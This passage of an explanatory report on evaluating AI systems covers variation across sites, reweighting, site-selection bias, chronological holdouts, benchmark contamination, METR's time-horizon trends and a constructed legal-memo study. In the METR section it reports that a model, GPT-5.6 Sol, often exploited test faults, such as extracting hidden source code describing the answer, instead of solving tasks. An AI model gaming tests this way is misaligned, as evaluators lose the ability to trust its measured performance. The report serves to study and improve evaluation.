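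The fourth column of the sepsis table is a small example. Suppose each health system had copied the average threshold of the other three instead of finding its own. The copied threshold would have been right in Oregon. In Michigan it would have been 34 instead of 14, so the alarm would have caught fewer than 60% of cases. At Emory and MetroHealth it would have been too low and produced extra false alarms. These errors can be seen only in the separate results, because the four copied thresholds and the four correct ones have the same average, 29.

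The pneumonia study shows why the evaluator should compute the result within each site before averaging. In a pooled AUC, a system gets credit for recognising which hospital a patient came from. A checker that flags errors in legal memos could similarly gain from learning that one office makes more errors. It would then look accurate on the pooled memos without helping a lawyer decide which of that office's memos to check. Information can also leak between sites through clients with files at two offices, so the evaluator should keep those clients' files out of the tuning data when either office is the test site.

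### Why "validated" is the wrong word

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is ever truly validated, because patients and measurement practices differ between hospitals and change over time. (The next section covers changes over time.) A good result at one outside hospital therefore shows only how the model performed there at that time.

One example is a model that predicts deaths among patients hospitalised with COVID-19. Across 24 groups of patients in 16 countries, it had an average AUC of 0.77, with a prediction interval from 0.63 to 0.87. The accuracy of its risk estimates varied much more. On average, 0.65 patients died for every death the model predicted, but the prediction interval for a new setting ran from 0.23 to 1.89. A hospital could therefore find that the model predicted about four times as many deaths as occurred, or only about half as many.

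Risk estimates are generally more fragile than rankings, according to Van Calster and colleagues. This would matter to the law firm if its lawyers reviewed only the memos that a checker gave more than a 5% chance of error. The checker might rank memos well at both offices, but if it underestimated the risk at the second, many bad memos would fall below the cut-off.

Van Calster and colleagues accept that good results with little variation across tens of varied sites would be reassuring, although their argument, taken literally, sets a standard that no test can meet, since there will always be another hospital. They object to treating validation as a status that a model acquires once. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* similarly warns that people may mistake the word "validated" for a sign of approval. A buyer learns more from the number and kinds of sites, the spread of results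 and the prediction interval than from that word.

### Evidence from workplaces

There is less evidence of this kind about AI assistants at work. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines randomized trials of a coding assistant at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers with the assistant completed 26% more tasks (standard error 10.3 percentage points, 95% interval 6% to 46%).

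The results varied between the companies, but the true effects may not have. If the three estimates were equally precise, each would have a standard error of about 18 points, and two of them could easily differ by 40 points by chance. The trials included 4,867 developers, a large sample for estimating the average effect at these companies, but a claim about a fourth company rests on a sample of only three companies. With so few, the multiplier of 12.7 makes the prediction interval too wide to be useful.

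A study of one company can't measure variation between companies, but it can show how much depends on review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company with a "2x mandate" for AI-assisted work. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues can review before accepting them) rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%.

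Out of every 100 pull requests at the start, 11 had no human review. If both shares apply to the same periods as the volumes, that number rose ninefold, to 99 out of 310, while the number with human review rose to about 2.4 times its starting level. A bank that requires a person to approve every change could not have expanded in the same way without more reviewers or faster reviews.

Reversals of earlier changes rose more slowly than output per developer (1.4 times against 1.8 times), which is somewhat reassuring about quality. But a company that reviews less may notice fewer faults. He and colleagues call their result an upper envelope, so other companies should not treat it as a forecast. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* similarly treats a single trial as evidence about one configuration of people, tasks and tools.

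### Reweighting the old site's data

Running a full trial at every new office is expensive, so an analyst may try to adjust the old office's results instead. The simplest method is to weight them by the new office's mix of cases, as the insurer did with its two kinds of complaint. At the first office, 1% of routine memos and 4% of complex memos still contained an error after review. Half of the second office's requests are complex, so the predicted error rate is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 4%, or 2.5%. The second office's actual rate is 10%, so this prediction is closer than the unadjusted 1.6% but still far too low. The calculation accounts for the different case mix but assumes that the second office's reviewers are as careful as the first's.

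Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out the general conditions for such adjustments in their 2014 theory of causal transportability. As Reynolds summarises it, the analyst draws a selection diagram that marks where the two settings may differ, then uses the theory to determine whether a causal effect in the new setting can be calculated from experiments in the old one and observations in the new one. If only the case mix differs, reweighting is enough, provided the old site has some cases of every kind and the analyst has recorded the features that matter. If the review process also differs, the analyst needs data about review at the new site.

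Collecting those data may cost less than running a full trial. The second office's lawyers could review a set of drafts with known errors under their normal deadlines. If they missed 40% of the errors in both routine and complex memos, the analyst could multiply that rate by the predicted share of faulty drafts, 25%, and get the correct 10%. The drafts would have to resemble the second office's own, and the lawyers would have to review them as they review ordinary work.

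A more elaborate method protects against some mistakes in the adjustment. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, developed it for evaluations in which the available human raters and AI outputs differ from those in actual use. For example, the raters may be young crowdworkers while the users of a health chatbot are older. The method combines a model that predicts ratings with weights that make the old sample resemble the new one. To improve the predictions, Guerdan and colleagues also ask a language model to rate each output as a person with given characteristics would. In simplified form:

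estimate = average prediction for the new cases + weighted average of the prediction errors on the old cases

The estimate is doubly robust, meaning it is valid if either the predictions or the weights are good enough. The table applies this to the two offices. The bad predictions put the error rate at 1% for every memo, and the bad weights treat the two offices as having the same case mix.

| Predictions | Weights | Average prediction | Correction | Estimate |
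|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 2.5% | 0 | 2.5% |
| Bad | Good | 1.0% | +1.5 | 2.5% |
| Good | Bad | 2.5% | 0 | 2.5% |
| Bad | Bad | 1.0% | +0.6 | 1.6% |

The first three rows agree, but all are wrong about the second office. Guerdan and colleagues assume no concept drift, meaning that the same output and rater characteristics lead to the same average ratings in both settings. The equivalent assumption fails at the second office because its reviewers let through more errors of the same kind. Adding review time to the model would help only if the first office had also reviewed some memos just as hurriedly.

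Reweighting also reduces precision. In this example, each complex memo from the first office gets four times the weight of a routine one, so 1,000 memos give about the same precision as 640 unweighted ones. The loss grows quickly when cases that are common at the new office are rare at the old one. Guerdan and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and on partly simulated versions of two rating datasets. The method's intervals stayed reliable under more sampling bias than those of competing methods, but these tests did not involve moving a system between organisations.

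Medical data give a rough idea of how much of a drop in performance case mix can explain. Van Calster and colleagues report that 104 models of heart disease had a median AUC of 0.76 in the data used to develop them and 0.64 in outside data. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised the outside AUC to 0.68, closing about a third of the gap. Some of the remaining gap probably reflects overfitting to the original data rather than differences between sites.

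### Which sites agree to take part

Every prediction interval in this section assumes that the tested sites resemble the next site. Organisations that volunteer for a trial are often keener, better staffed or more confident that the system will work. Site-selection bias occurs when these differences are related to the result.

Hunt Allcott studied 111 randomized trials of an American energy-saving programme in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (2015). Predictions based on the first ten sites substantially overstated the savings at the next 101, even though Allcott had detailed household data to adjust for differences. One reason was that electricity companies in more environmentally minded areas adopted the programme earlier, and their customers responded more strongly.

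A similar pattern could account for the whole gain in the five-office example. Suppose the true gains across all offices average 5 points with a standard deviation of 6, and the keenest tenth volunteer. If the correlation between keenness and gain is 0.5, the volunteers will gain about 10 points on average. Recruiting more volunteers would narrow the interval around 10 without moving it towards 5.

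The bias can also make a model look worse than it would elsewhere. University hospitals carry out much of the research on medical AI, and the second Epic model did worst at the two health systems that consisted only of specialist referral centres. A study confined to such hospitals would have understated how well the model worked at the other two. Van Calster and colleagues warn that publication can add bias too, because when journals require one outside test, researchers may report the site where the model did well.

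The best protection against an unrepresentative set of sites is to list all eligible sites and invite a random sample, just as one would sample complaints or legal requests. Some will refuse, so the evaluator should report how many did and compare them with the participants on size, case mix, workload and earlier use of AI. If refusals are common, offering to pay for staff time may bring in some reluctant sites. Their results are especially informative about the sites that still refuse.

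## Predicting later performance with chronological holdouts

A trial run in several offices during the same months can show how much results vary between offices, but not how they will change by next year, when the firm will use the product. By then clients will have brought new problems, courts will have decided new cases, and the vendor may have replaced the model. A claim that the product "will still work" could be about a frozen system, a service that keeps changing, or systems nobody has built yet.

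| Claim | What may change | What to sample |
|---|---|---|
| A frozen system will do as well on later cases | The cases | Cases dated after the system was frozen, from several separate months |
| A service will do as well in a later period | Cases, users, model, prompts and documents | Whole periods of the running service, with a random sample of cases from each |
| Future systems will follow a trend | The systems themselves | Systems released after the forecast, from several lineages if possible |

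Cases from the same month share the same news and changes in the law, so the evaluator should treat months as clusters even when the system is frozen. When the evaluator estimates a trend across systems, each new system adds one data point, however many tasks it attempts.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives an example of a changing service. The estimated share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's coding agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. According to a Russian-language news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI warns that staff may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved.

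Such a change could greatly affect the success rate. The agents succeeded on 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks writing code to run and serve models. If staff moved from an even mix of the two to 80% monitoring, the success rate would rise from 52% to 68% without any improvement in the agents. The higher rate would still describe the service correctly, but to learn whether the agents had improved, OpenAI would need to run old and new builds on the same tasks, as in the test of an update.

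### Cut date, gap and horizon

The cut date is the last day whose information the forecaster may use. Suppose the firm wants to predict the share of finished memos with an error one year ahead, and some errors take three months to come to light. It can test its method on past data as follows:

1. Fix a cut date, such as 1 January 2025, and the month the claim is about, January 2026.
2. Restore the model, prompt, legal database and error records to their state on the cut date.
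3. Leave out memos from October to December 2024, because some of their errors had not yet come to light.
4. Tune the system or fit the forecast on the earlier memos, freeze it, and record a prediction with an interval.
5. Compare the prediction with the memos from January 2026, after waiting three months for their errors to appear.
6. Move the cut forward and repeat everything from step 2.

The gap in step 3 is easy to forget because today's records show every error in the autumn memos. Using those errors would give the forecaster information from after the cut. Counting the memos as correct because nobody had complained by the cut would make the error rate look too low. The gap also lengthens the forecast horizon, the time from the last data used to the date the claim is about, from 12 months to 15.

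Investors have long tested trading rules this way. *The New Quant* (2025), a survey of language models in finance, recommends a strict publication cutoff for each round of testing, embargo periods, and a rolling test that moves forward through time.

Old data can be hard to restore because people revise records. The energy company Enron drastically changed its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many financial databases no longer hold the original figures. A legal database may have added a warning to an old case that a later court overruled. A system given that warning has information that no lawyer had at the time.

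### Overlapping windows and long horizons

With three years of monthly error rates, the firm could make a 12-month forecast from each of 25 cut dates. But the forecasts made in January and February cover 11 of the same months. If an unexpected change in the law raises the error rate in June, both forecasts will be inaccurate.

The loss of information is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose the error rate moves up or down by an independent random amount each month, and the firm always predicts no change. The errors of forecasts made k months apart then have a correlation of 1 − k/h for k up to h, where h is the forecast horizon in months. The table shows how precisely three years of data measure the average forecast error.

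| Horizon | Monthly forecasts with a known result | Windows that do not overlap | Worth about this many independent forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 34 | 12 | 12 |
| 12 months | 25 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 24 months | 13 | 1 | 1.2 |

Three years of data can test a three-month forecast reasonably well but can hardly test a two-year forecast. Moving the cutoff forward a day at a time instead of a month at a time would produce hundreds more forecasts but almost no new information. The evaluator can still use overlapping windows if the standard error accounts for the overlap.

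A good record at three months doesn't show that a system will still perform well at two years, because slow changes are hard to detect over a short period. Suppose the share of memos with an error starts at 1.6% and rises by 0.1 points a month. After three months it is 1.9%, and a sample of 1,000 memos, with a standard error of about 0.4 points, would probably not reveal the change. After two years the rate is 4%, more than double the starting rate.

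### Benchmarks with dated items

For a frozen language model, the cut is usually the date its training data ends. If a benchmark records when each item was published, an evaluator can compare scores on items from before and after the cut. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison with problems from programming contests. DeepSeek's models did much worse on LeetCode problems published from September 2023 on than on older ones. Their scores on problems from other sites were steadier, which suggests that the models had trained on some of the older LeetCode problems.

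A fall in scores after the cutoff does not prove contamination, because the later items may be harder. A second model with a later cutoff can help separate contamination from difficulty. For example, the first model's training data might end in December and the second's the following June.

| | Questions from last year | Questions from January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Model with data to December | 70% | 55% |
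| Model with data to June | 76% | 70% |

The newer model could have seen both sets during training, so its 6-point fall suggests that the later questions are harder. The older model fell by 15 points, and contamination might explain the remaining 9. With 500 independent questions in each set, the 95% interval for those 9 points runs from about 1 to 17, before accounting for both models having answered the same questions.

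This calculation assumes that the later questions are harder by the same amount for both models and that the newer model had an equal chance to memorize both sets. The second assumption is doubtful because recent questions have had less time to spread across the web. Part of the newer model's fall may therefore also be due to contamination, in which case the 9-point estimate would be too low.

Human scores offer another check on difficulty. *MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tested models on mathematics competitions soon after the problems came out. It compared results on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, using human contestants' scores to adjust for the difference in difficulty. Most models still did better on the 2024 exam than the adjustment predicted.

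METR faced a similar question in 2026, with public and private tasks instead of old and new ones. Removing the public tasks cut its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR (2026) traced nearly all of the drop to five public tasks on which the model did well. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and the model is also good at similar optimisation tasks elsewhere. METR's analyst suspects the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

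Scores can also fall because a model's knowledge is out of date. If a statute changed in March, a model trained on data up to the previous December may still give the old answer in June. A researcher who studies reasoning might want to remove such questions, but the firm should keep them because its lawyers would receive the same wrong answers.

### How later information leaks into backtests

Researchers can test a language model's forecasts of elections, prices and other events without waiting for the results by running a backtest. In 2025, for instance, they might ask the model to forecast the events of 2024 as if they had not happened yet. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how information from after the supposed forecast date can still reach the model.

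Backtesting only on questions whose answers are already known can reveal those answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher uses the question in a 2025 backtest. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so only a "no" could be known by 2025, and a model that has the year of the test can rule out "yes" without forecasting.

Paleka and colleagues estimate that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in another had this kind of flaw. If 10% of questions are flawed, a model that gets all of those right and 70% of the others will score 73%. That error is small when judging whether the model is any good, but it could change the result of a close comparison with human forecasters.

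Questions written from news reports after the events can hint at their answers. News reports cover events that happened more often than events that didn't, and someone who already knows the story tends to ask oddly specific questions. One dataset asked whether police would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Weak classifiers could answer over 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly by using shortcuts in the questions.

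Search engines leak later information even when the researcher restricts results by date. Some pages have the wrong date, and others have changed since publication. Paleka and colleagues found a page dated January 2024 that mentioned a Nobel Prize announced that October. A search for "jan 6" limited to dates before 2020 also returned pages about US politics, although the date had no strong link to politics until the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. The search engine ranks old pages using later data, so correct dates would not fix this problem.

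Finally, a model's training data may cover events after its stated cutoff. GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and responded that it did not know when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year. When its instructions gave the cutoff as November instead, it produced the correct date, 15 November. Paleka and colleagues accept that this could have been a guess, since people were already discussing the visit in October.

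They recommend keeping a question only if the researcher could have confirmed every possible answer by the test date. For search, the safest choice is an archive saved at the time, with an old or simple ranking method, though this may find less useful material. A model's release date is a firmer limit on its knowledge than its stated cutoff, as long as nobody updates its weights or instructions afterwards. These precautions leave fewer usable questions.

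The questions that remain may depend on one another. A model that correctly guesses the winner of a presidential election can do well on dozens of questions about the next year's policies. Those questions form a cluster, and a model that puts all its probability on one candidate has a much better chance of topping the leaderboard than one that reports the probabilities it actually estimates. The cleanest solution is to ask about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, wait for the outcomes, and compute the uncertainty by event.

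### METR's trend as a forecast

Claims about future systems need a measure that works for old and new systems alike. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is the best-known attempt. For a task that takes a person time t, METR models the chance of success as:

chance of success = 1/[1 + (t/h)^β]

The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% time horizon and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours.

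Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, January 2026) expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and gave new estimates of how fast the horizon doubles. The estimated doubling time depends strongly on which models are included. The table extends each trend from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a measured horizon of 320 minutes (5.3 hours) at its release in November 2025.

| Trend fitted to models since | Doubling time | After 3 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
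|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 7 hours | 19 hours | 70 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 9 hours | 37 hours | 250 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 11 hours | 90 hours | 1,600 hours |

After three months, the fastest trend's forecast is about 1.5 times the slowest's. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, a factor of about four, so the result for one new model at that point could be consistent with all three trends. Passing a three-month test would therefore provide very little evidence about which trend is right, even though their forecasts differ by a factor of more than 20 after two years.

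The slower trend underpredicts the horizon measured in November 2025. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023. A doubling time of 207 days, close to METR's original estimate of seven months, implies about 95 minutes by November 2025, less than a third of the 320 minutes measured. This is not a true holdout, because the 207-day estimate uses data that run into 2025.

A crude refit at earlier cutoff dates comes closer. The next table shows the growth rate from GPT-4 to a leading model at each cutoff, and the result of extrapolating that rate to November 2025.

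| Cut | Leading model and its horizon | Implied doubling time | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 60 minutes | 174 days | 178 minutes | 320 minutes |
| April 2025 | o3, 121 minutes | 149 days | 339 minutes | 320 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, 214 minutes | 148 days | 357 minutes | 320 minutes |

Two of the three forecasts are close, but all three predict the same measurement, so they are not independent tests of the method. The calculation also uses results from a task set that did not exist at any of the cutoff dates. With METR's older task set, the February forecast is 137 minutes against a measured 289, a proportionally larger miss, so the revised data made the method look better than it would have at the time.

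METR published its estimate of a seven-month doubling time in March 2025, so later models can test it. In a January 2026 note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) reported that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since. The estimated rate would have multiplied them by only 2.4.

### Revisions and the 16-hour limit

Until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation contained a mistake that made its curves slightly too shallow. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The January figures above predate the correction. At a doubling time of 89 days, a 20% reduction equals about four weeks of growth, so the correction affects a long forecast less than the choice of trend does.

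Other choices matter more. In its March post, METR estimated that the choice of tasks alone often leaves a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. The curve for Opus 4.6 is also surprisingly sensitive to easy tasks. Counting all the model's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes lowers its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improves its results. With no failures on short tasks to fit, the curve can fall more steeply.

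*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines errors in the human completion times. These errors could move individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but they changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that doubles the estimated length of every task doubles all the horizons but does not change their growth rate. An error that grows with task length would change the growth rate, and could arise, for example, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for this.

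The task set has also become too easy. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning since 8 May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. No task takes longer than 30 hours. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other times are estimates.

New models can also behave in ways that did not arise in older measurements. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited faults in the tests instead of solving the task, for instance by extracting hidden source code that described the answer. In June, METR (2026) reported that the model's horizon depends heavily on how the evaluator detects and scores such attempts. A forecaster should state in advance how they will count toward the predicted outcome.

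In November, METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that needs judgement. AI models designed evaluations for METR staff, who considered none of them useful. Longer tasks should raise the limit on what METR can measure, but they also change the quantity that earlier forecasts predicted.

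### Forecasts registered in advance

A dated forecast avoids most of the problems of backtesting, because nobody knows the answer when the forecast is made. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest 50% horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. Two months later, after Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

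She may well be right, but the January task set can't show whether she is, because nearly all of her range lies above 16 hours, where METR considers its measurements unreliable. Even the 12-hour estimate had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Suppose a panel of experts surveyed in April predicts the best 80% horizon at the end of the year, and their median answer is 3.4 hours. In May, a new model reaches 3.1 hours. Even with a doubling time of 196 days, the best horizon would grow from 3.1 to 3.4 hours in less than four weeks.

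The median expert in this example was probably too cautious. That would still be weak evidence about experts' forecasts in general, since everyone on the panel was forecasting the same quantity. The 80% horizon also depends on the shape of the curve, and METR found that other reasonable curves could double it for recent models. A forecasting question about this horizon should specify the task set, the calculation method and the date.

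METR's horizon is also a poor substitute for a forecast about ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 essay on Ramez Naam's site, argues that from June to October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents could reliably complete grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The horizon on these tasks is certainly shorter than on METR's. In October, OpenAI's agents completed slightly under half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, whereas METR had estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours in February.

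The rate of growth is less clear. In October the agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, compared with 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March. If the mix of tasks stayed similar, the length of task they could complete 23% of the time more than doubled in those seven months. Naam's essay uses an 80% success rate and a shorter period, so both results can be true. A forecast of performance on OpenAI's research tasks should use past results on those tasks.

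### When the pattern itself changes

A rolling evaluation measures how wrong past forecasts were, but it can't show how wrong the next one will be if something changes for the first time. As in Goodman's emerald example, "progress continues at the same rate" and "progress continues at the same rate until October 2025 and then doubles" predict the same results before that October, so no backtest on those results can distinguish them.

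Something like the second hypothesis may have held at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimates that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributes most of the acceleration to using AI in research. A forecaster extending the old rate would have predicted only about half of the following year's gain.

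The evidence for a change is inconclusive. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's cautions that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow and that the index measures tasks that are easy to check.

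The choice of models also matters. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's assessment, notes that the publicly released models could be read as showing steady growth with one sudden jump. The acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are added, and an outside forecaster would not have had access to those. OpenAI's version of a similar index shows a much smaller increase, with frontier models gaining 16.4 points a year since August 2025, against Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024.

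Chronological holdouts are still useful because past windows can contain changes too. METR's trend sped up around 2024, so forecasts from earlier cutoffs show how badly a steady extrapolation did across at least one change. But for a claim about future changes, the independent unit is the change, and one or two are far too few to estimate how large the next will be. The spread of past errors is best treated as a minimum for the uncertainty, especially at long horizons.

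The forecaster can also state the conditions the forecast depends on and stop using the forecast when those conditions no longer hold. For periods that no study has sampled, Reynolds suggests declaring what will trigger a retest. The law firm might retest its product whenever the vendor changes the model, the legal database changes supplier or a new statute affects a common type of request.

Results can also trigger a retest. Suppose the firm makes an 80% interval for each quarter's error rate and withdraws the forecast after two misses in a row. If the intervals are accurate and the misses are independent, any given pair of consecutive quarters has a 4% chance of a false alarm. A gradual change would take longer to detect, and the firm would have sent six months of memos by the time two bad quarters had passed.

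## Planning and joining several claims: a worked legal-research study

A firm that wants to use an AI product in two offices and through several updates is making several of these claims at once. It needs a plan that tests each claim and a way to tell whether the results together support the conclusion it wants. Reynolds works through such a plan for a group of employment lawyers in Ontario. The results are invented to illustrate the method, so they are not evidence about any real product.

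The group is considering an application that answers a lawyer's research question with a one-page memo, using the legal database the firm subscribes to. The underlying model scored well on a benchmark that supplies the legal text with each question. The firm would allow the application for only two types of question: whether a termination clause in an employment contract is enforceable, and how much notice a dismissed employee should reasonably have received. A lawyer would review every memo line by line before it left the firm.

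### The design

The firm develops the prompt, inclusion rule and scoring rubric on older closed files. It then freezes the model build, database index, retrieval settings, prompt, drafting template, citation checker and written review instructions. It tests on a later block of files that nobody used during development, taking 200 requests of each type, one from each client file.

Taking one request per file avoids clustering by client, but without weights the result describes the average file and not the average request.

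Before the application runs, two lawyers who supervise this kind of work independently list the controlling authorities (the statutes and decisions that govern the answer) for each request. They settle disagreements where they can and mark the rest as disputed. Preparing the lists first prevents the application's search results from influencing the lists it will be judged against.

The application then writes two drafts for each request, one under ordinary conditions and one after the firm has placed irrelevant cases on a similar topic near the top of the search results. This alteration was not used in development and does not change the correct answer. The two drafts go to different reviewing lawyers, so that nobody sees both. Blind scorers check each draft for defects, the assigned lawyer reviews it, and different blind scorers check the final memo.

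A memo has a substantive defect if a citation leads to nothing, if a cited passage does not support the statement attached to it, or if the memo omits an authority on the list. The firm fixes its decision rule before it opens the later files:

- The claim is supported if the upper 95% bound on the rate of defects in final memos is below 3% and no final memo contains a citation that leads to nothing.
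- The claim is defeated if the lower 95% bound is above 3% or such a citation remains.
- Any other result leaves the claim unresolved.

The 3% limit is the firm's own choice, which it has to justify by the harm that a defective memo could do.

### The constructed results

| Request type and search results | Drafts with a defect | Final memos with a defect | Exact 95% bound | Final citations that lead to nothing | Verdict |
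|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, ordinary | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | Upper 2.35% | 0 | Supported |
| Termination clause, altered | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | Upper 3.11% | 0 | Unresolved |
| Reasonable notice, ordinary | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | Lower 5.90% | 2 | Defeated |
| Reasonable notice, altered | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | Lower 8.41% | 3 | Defeated |
| Later build or database index | No data | No data | None | No data | Unresolved |

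The two request types differ much more after review than before it. Under ordinary conditions, 19% of termination-clause drafts and 26% of reasonable-notice drafts had a defect. Review reduced the number of defective memos by 97% for termination clauses but only 65% for reasonable notice. If the firm had tested review only on termination clauses and applied that reduction to the reasonable-notice drafts, it would have predicted defects in 0.7% of final reasonable-notice memos instead of 9%.

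The unresolved claim had one more defective memo than the supported one. That difference is no evidence that the irrelevant cases made the final memos worse, but it leaves the firm without enough evidence to approve use under those conditions. Pooling the two rows would give three defects in 400 memos and an upper bound of 1.9%, but it would count every request twice and describe an even mix of ordinary and altered searches that neither claim covers.

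The firm could collect more requests for the unresolved claim, but if it keeps adding requests until the bound drops below 3%, it gives itself repeated chances to pass a bad product. It should fix the size of the second sample in advance and choose a bound that accounts for the first attempt.

### How to compute an exact bound

An exact upper bound is the defect rate at which a result this good or better would have only a 5% chance of occurring. If the requests are independent and each has the same probability p of ending in a defective memo, the chance of at most one defect in 200 requests is:

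(1 − p)^200 + 200 × p × (1 − p)^199

Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives 2.35%. You can also check the decision rule without solving for p. At a true rate of 3%, the chance of at most one defect is 1.6%, so one defect passes. The chance of at most two is 5.9%, so two defects fail.

The lower bound is the defect rate at which a result this bad or worse would have a 5% chance of occurring. For 18 defects, it is 5.90%. If the true rate were 3%, fewer than one in 10,000 tests would produce 18 or more defects.

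With no defects, the first formula reduces to (1 − p)^200 = 0.05, which gives an upper bound of about 1.5%. None of the termination-clause memos cited a source that doesn't exist, but this result is compatible with a rate as high as one in 67 memos. At that rate, a firm that writes 2,000 such memos a year would send out about 30 with a false citation.

Researchers can use the same arithmetic to see how demanding the test is before they run it. With 200 requests, a claim can pass only if there is at most one defect.

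| True defect rate | Chance of at most one defect in 200 |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 94% |
| 0.5% | 74% |
| 1% | 40% |
| 2% | 9% |
| 3% | 1.6% |

A product with a true defect rate of 1%, a third of the firm's limit, would fail the test more often than it passed. Testing about 300 requests of each type would raise its chance of passing to roughly 80%, because the firm could then accept up to four defects. A firm that expects a rate near 1% should calculate this before it fixes the sample size.

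The firm is also testing four claims, and Reynolds gives no guarantee about the set as a whole. If the true rate were exactly 3% in all four conditions, the chance that at least one would wrongly pass could be as high as 6.5%, about four times the 1.6% chance for a single condition. A firm that plans to approve whichever conditions pass may want stricter bounds for each.

### When the same lawyers review many memos

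The final memos are not fully independent, even with one request per client file, because the same lawyers review many of them. One careless reviewer could let several defects through. Reynolds uses the simple bound to keep the example readable and recommends a clustered analysis for a real study.

The supported verdict is fragile. A rough correction divides both the requests and the defects by the design effect. At a design effect of about 1.4, one defect in 200 becomes 0.7 in 140, and the upper bound reaches 3%. If ten lawyers each review 20 of the memos, an intra-cluster correlation of only 0.023 produces that design effect.

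Such a correlation would arise if one of the ten lawyers left a defect in 5% of memos and the other nine left none. The expected total would still be one defect in 200, as in the constructed result, but the design effect would be about 1.9. The test could not detect the correlation, because a single defect gives almost no information about how much reviewers differ.

Spreading the memos over more reviewers would lower the design effect. With 40 lawyers reviewing five memos each and the same correlation, it would be about 1.2, and the claim would still pass. If the firm's claim covers only its present ten lawyers, each with the same share of the work, differences between them add no sampling error and the correction is unnecessary. That claim is narrower, and it might not hold after the firm hires another lawyer.

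### Claims that cross several boundaries

The supported result concerns one build in one office during one period. The firm may want to use a new build, open the service to a second office and continue it next year. With two builds, two offices and two periods, there are eight combinations.

| | First office, test period | First office, later period | Second office, test period | Second office, later period |
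|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen build | Tested | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| New build | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |

The study leaves seven of the eight cells empty. It provides a little evidence about time, because the test files are later than the development files, but it has only one step forward in time and no data from the period when the firm will use the application.

Testing one change at a time may not be enough. Suppose further studies find defect rates of 1% for the old build in the first office, 1% for the new build there, and 2% for the old build in the second office. If the effects of the two changes add up, the new build will have a rate of 2% in the second office. But suppose the new build writes longer memos, which lawyers in the first office read in full and lawyers in the second office, who have less time, only skim. The new build's rate in the second office could then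 be 8%, even though all three studies were accurate.

Statisticians call the departure from simple addition an interaction. If a is the rate for the old build in the first office, b for the new build in the first office, c for the old build in the second office and d for the new build in the second office, then:

interaction = d − b − c + a

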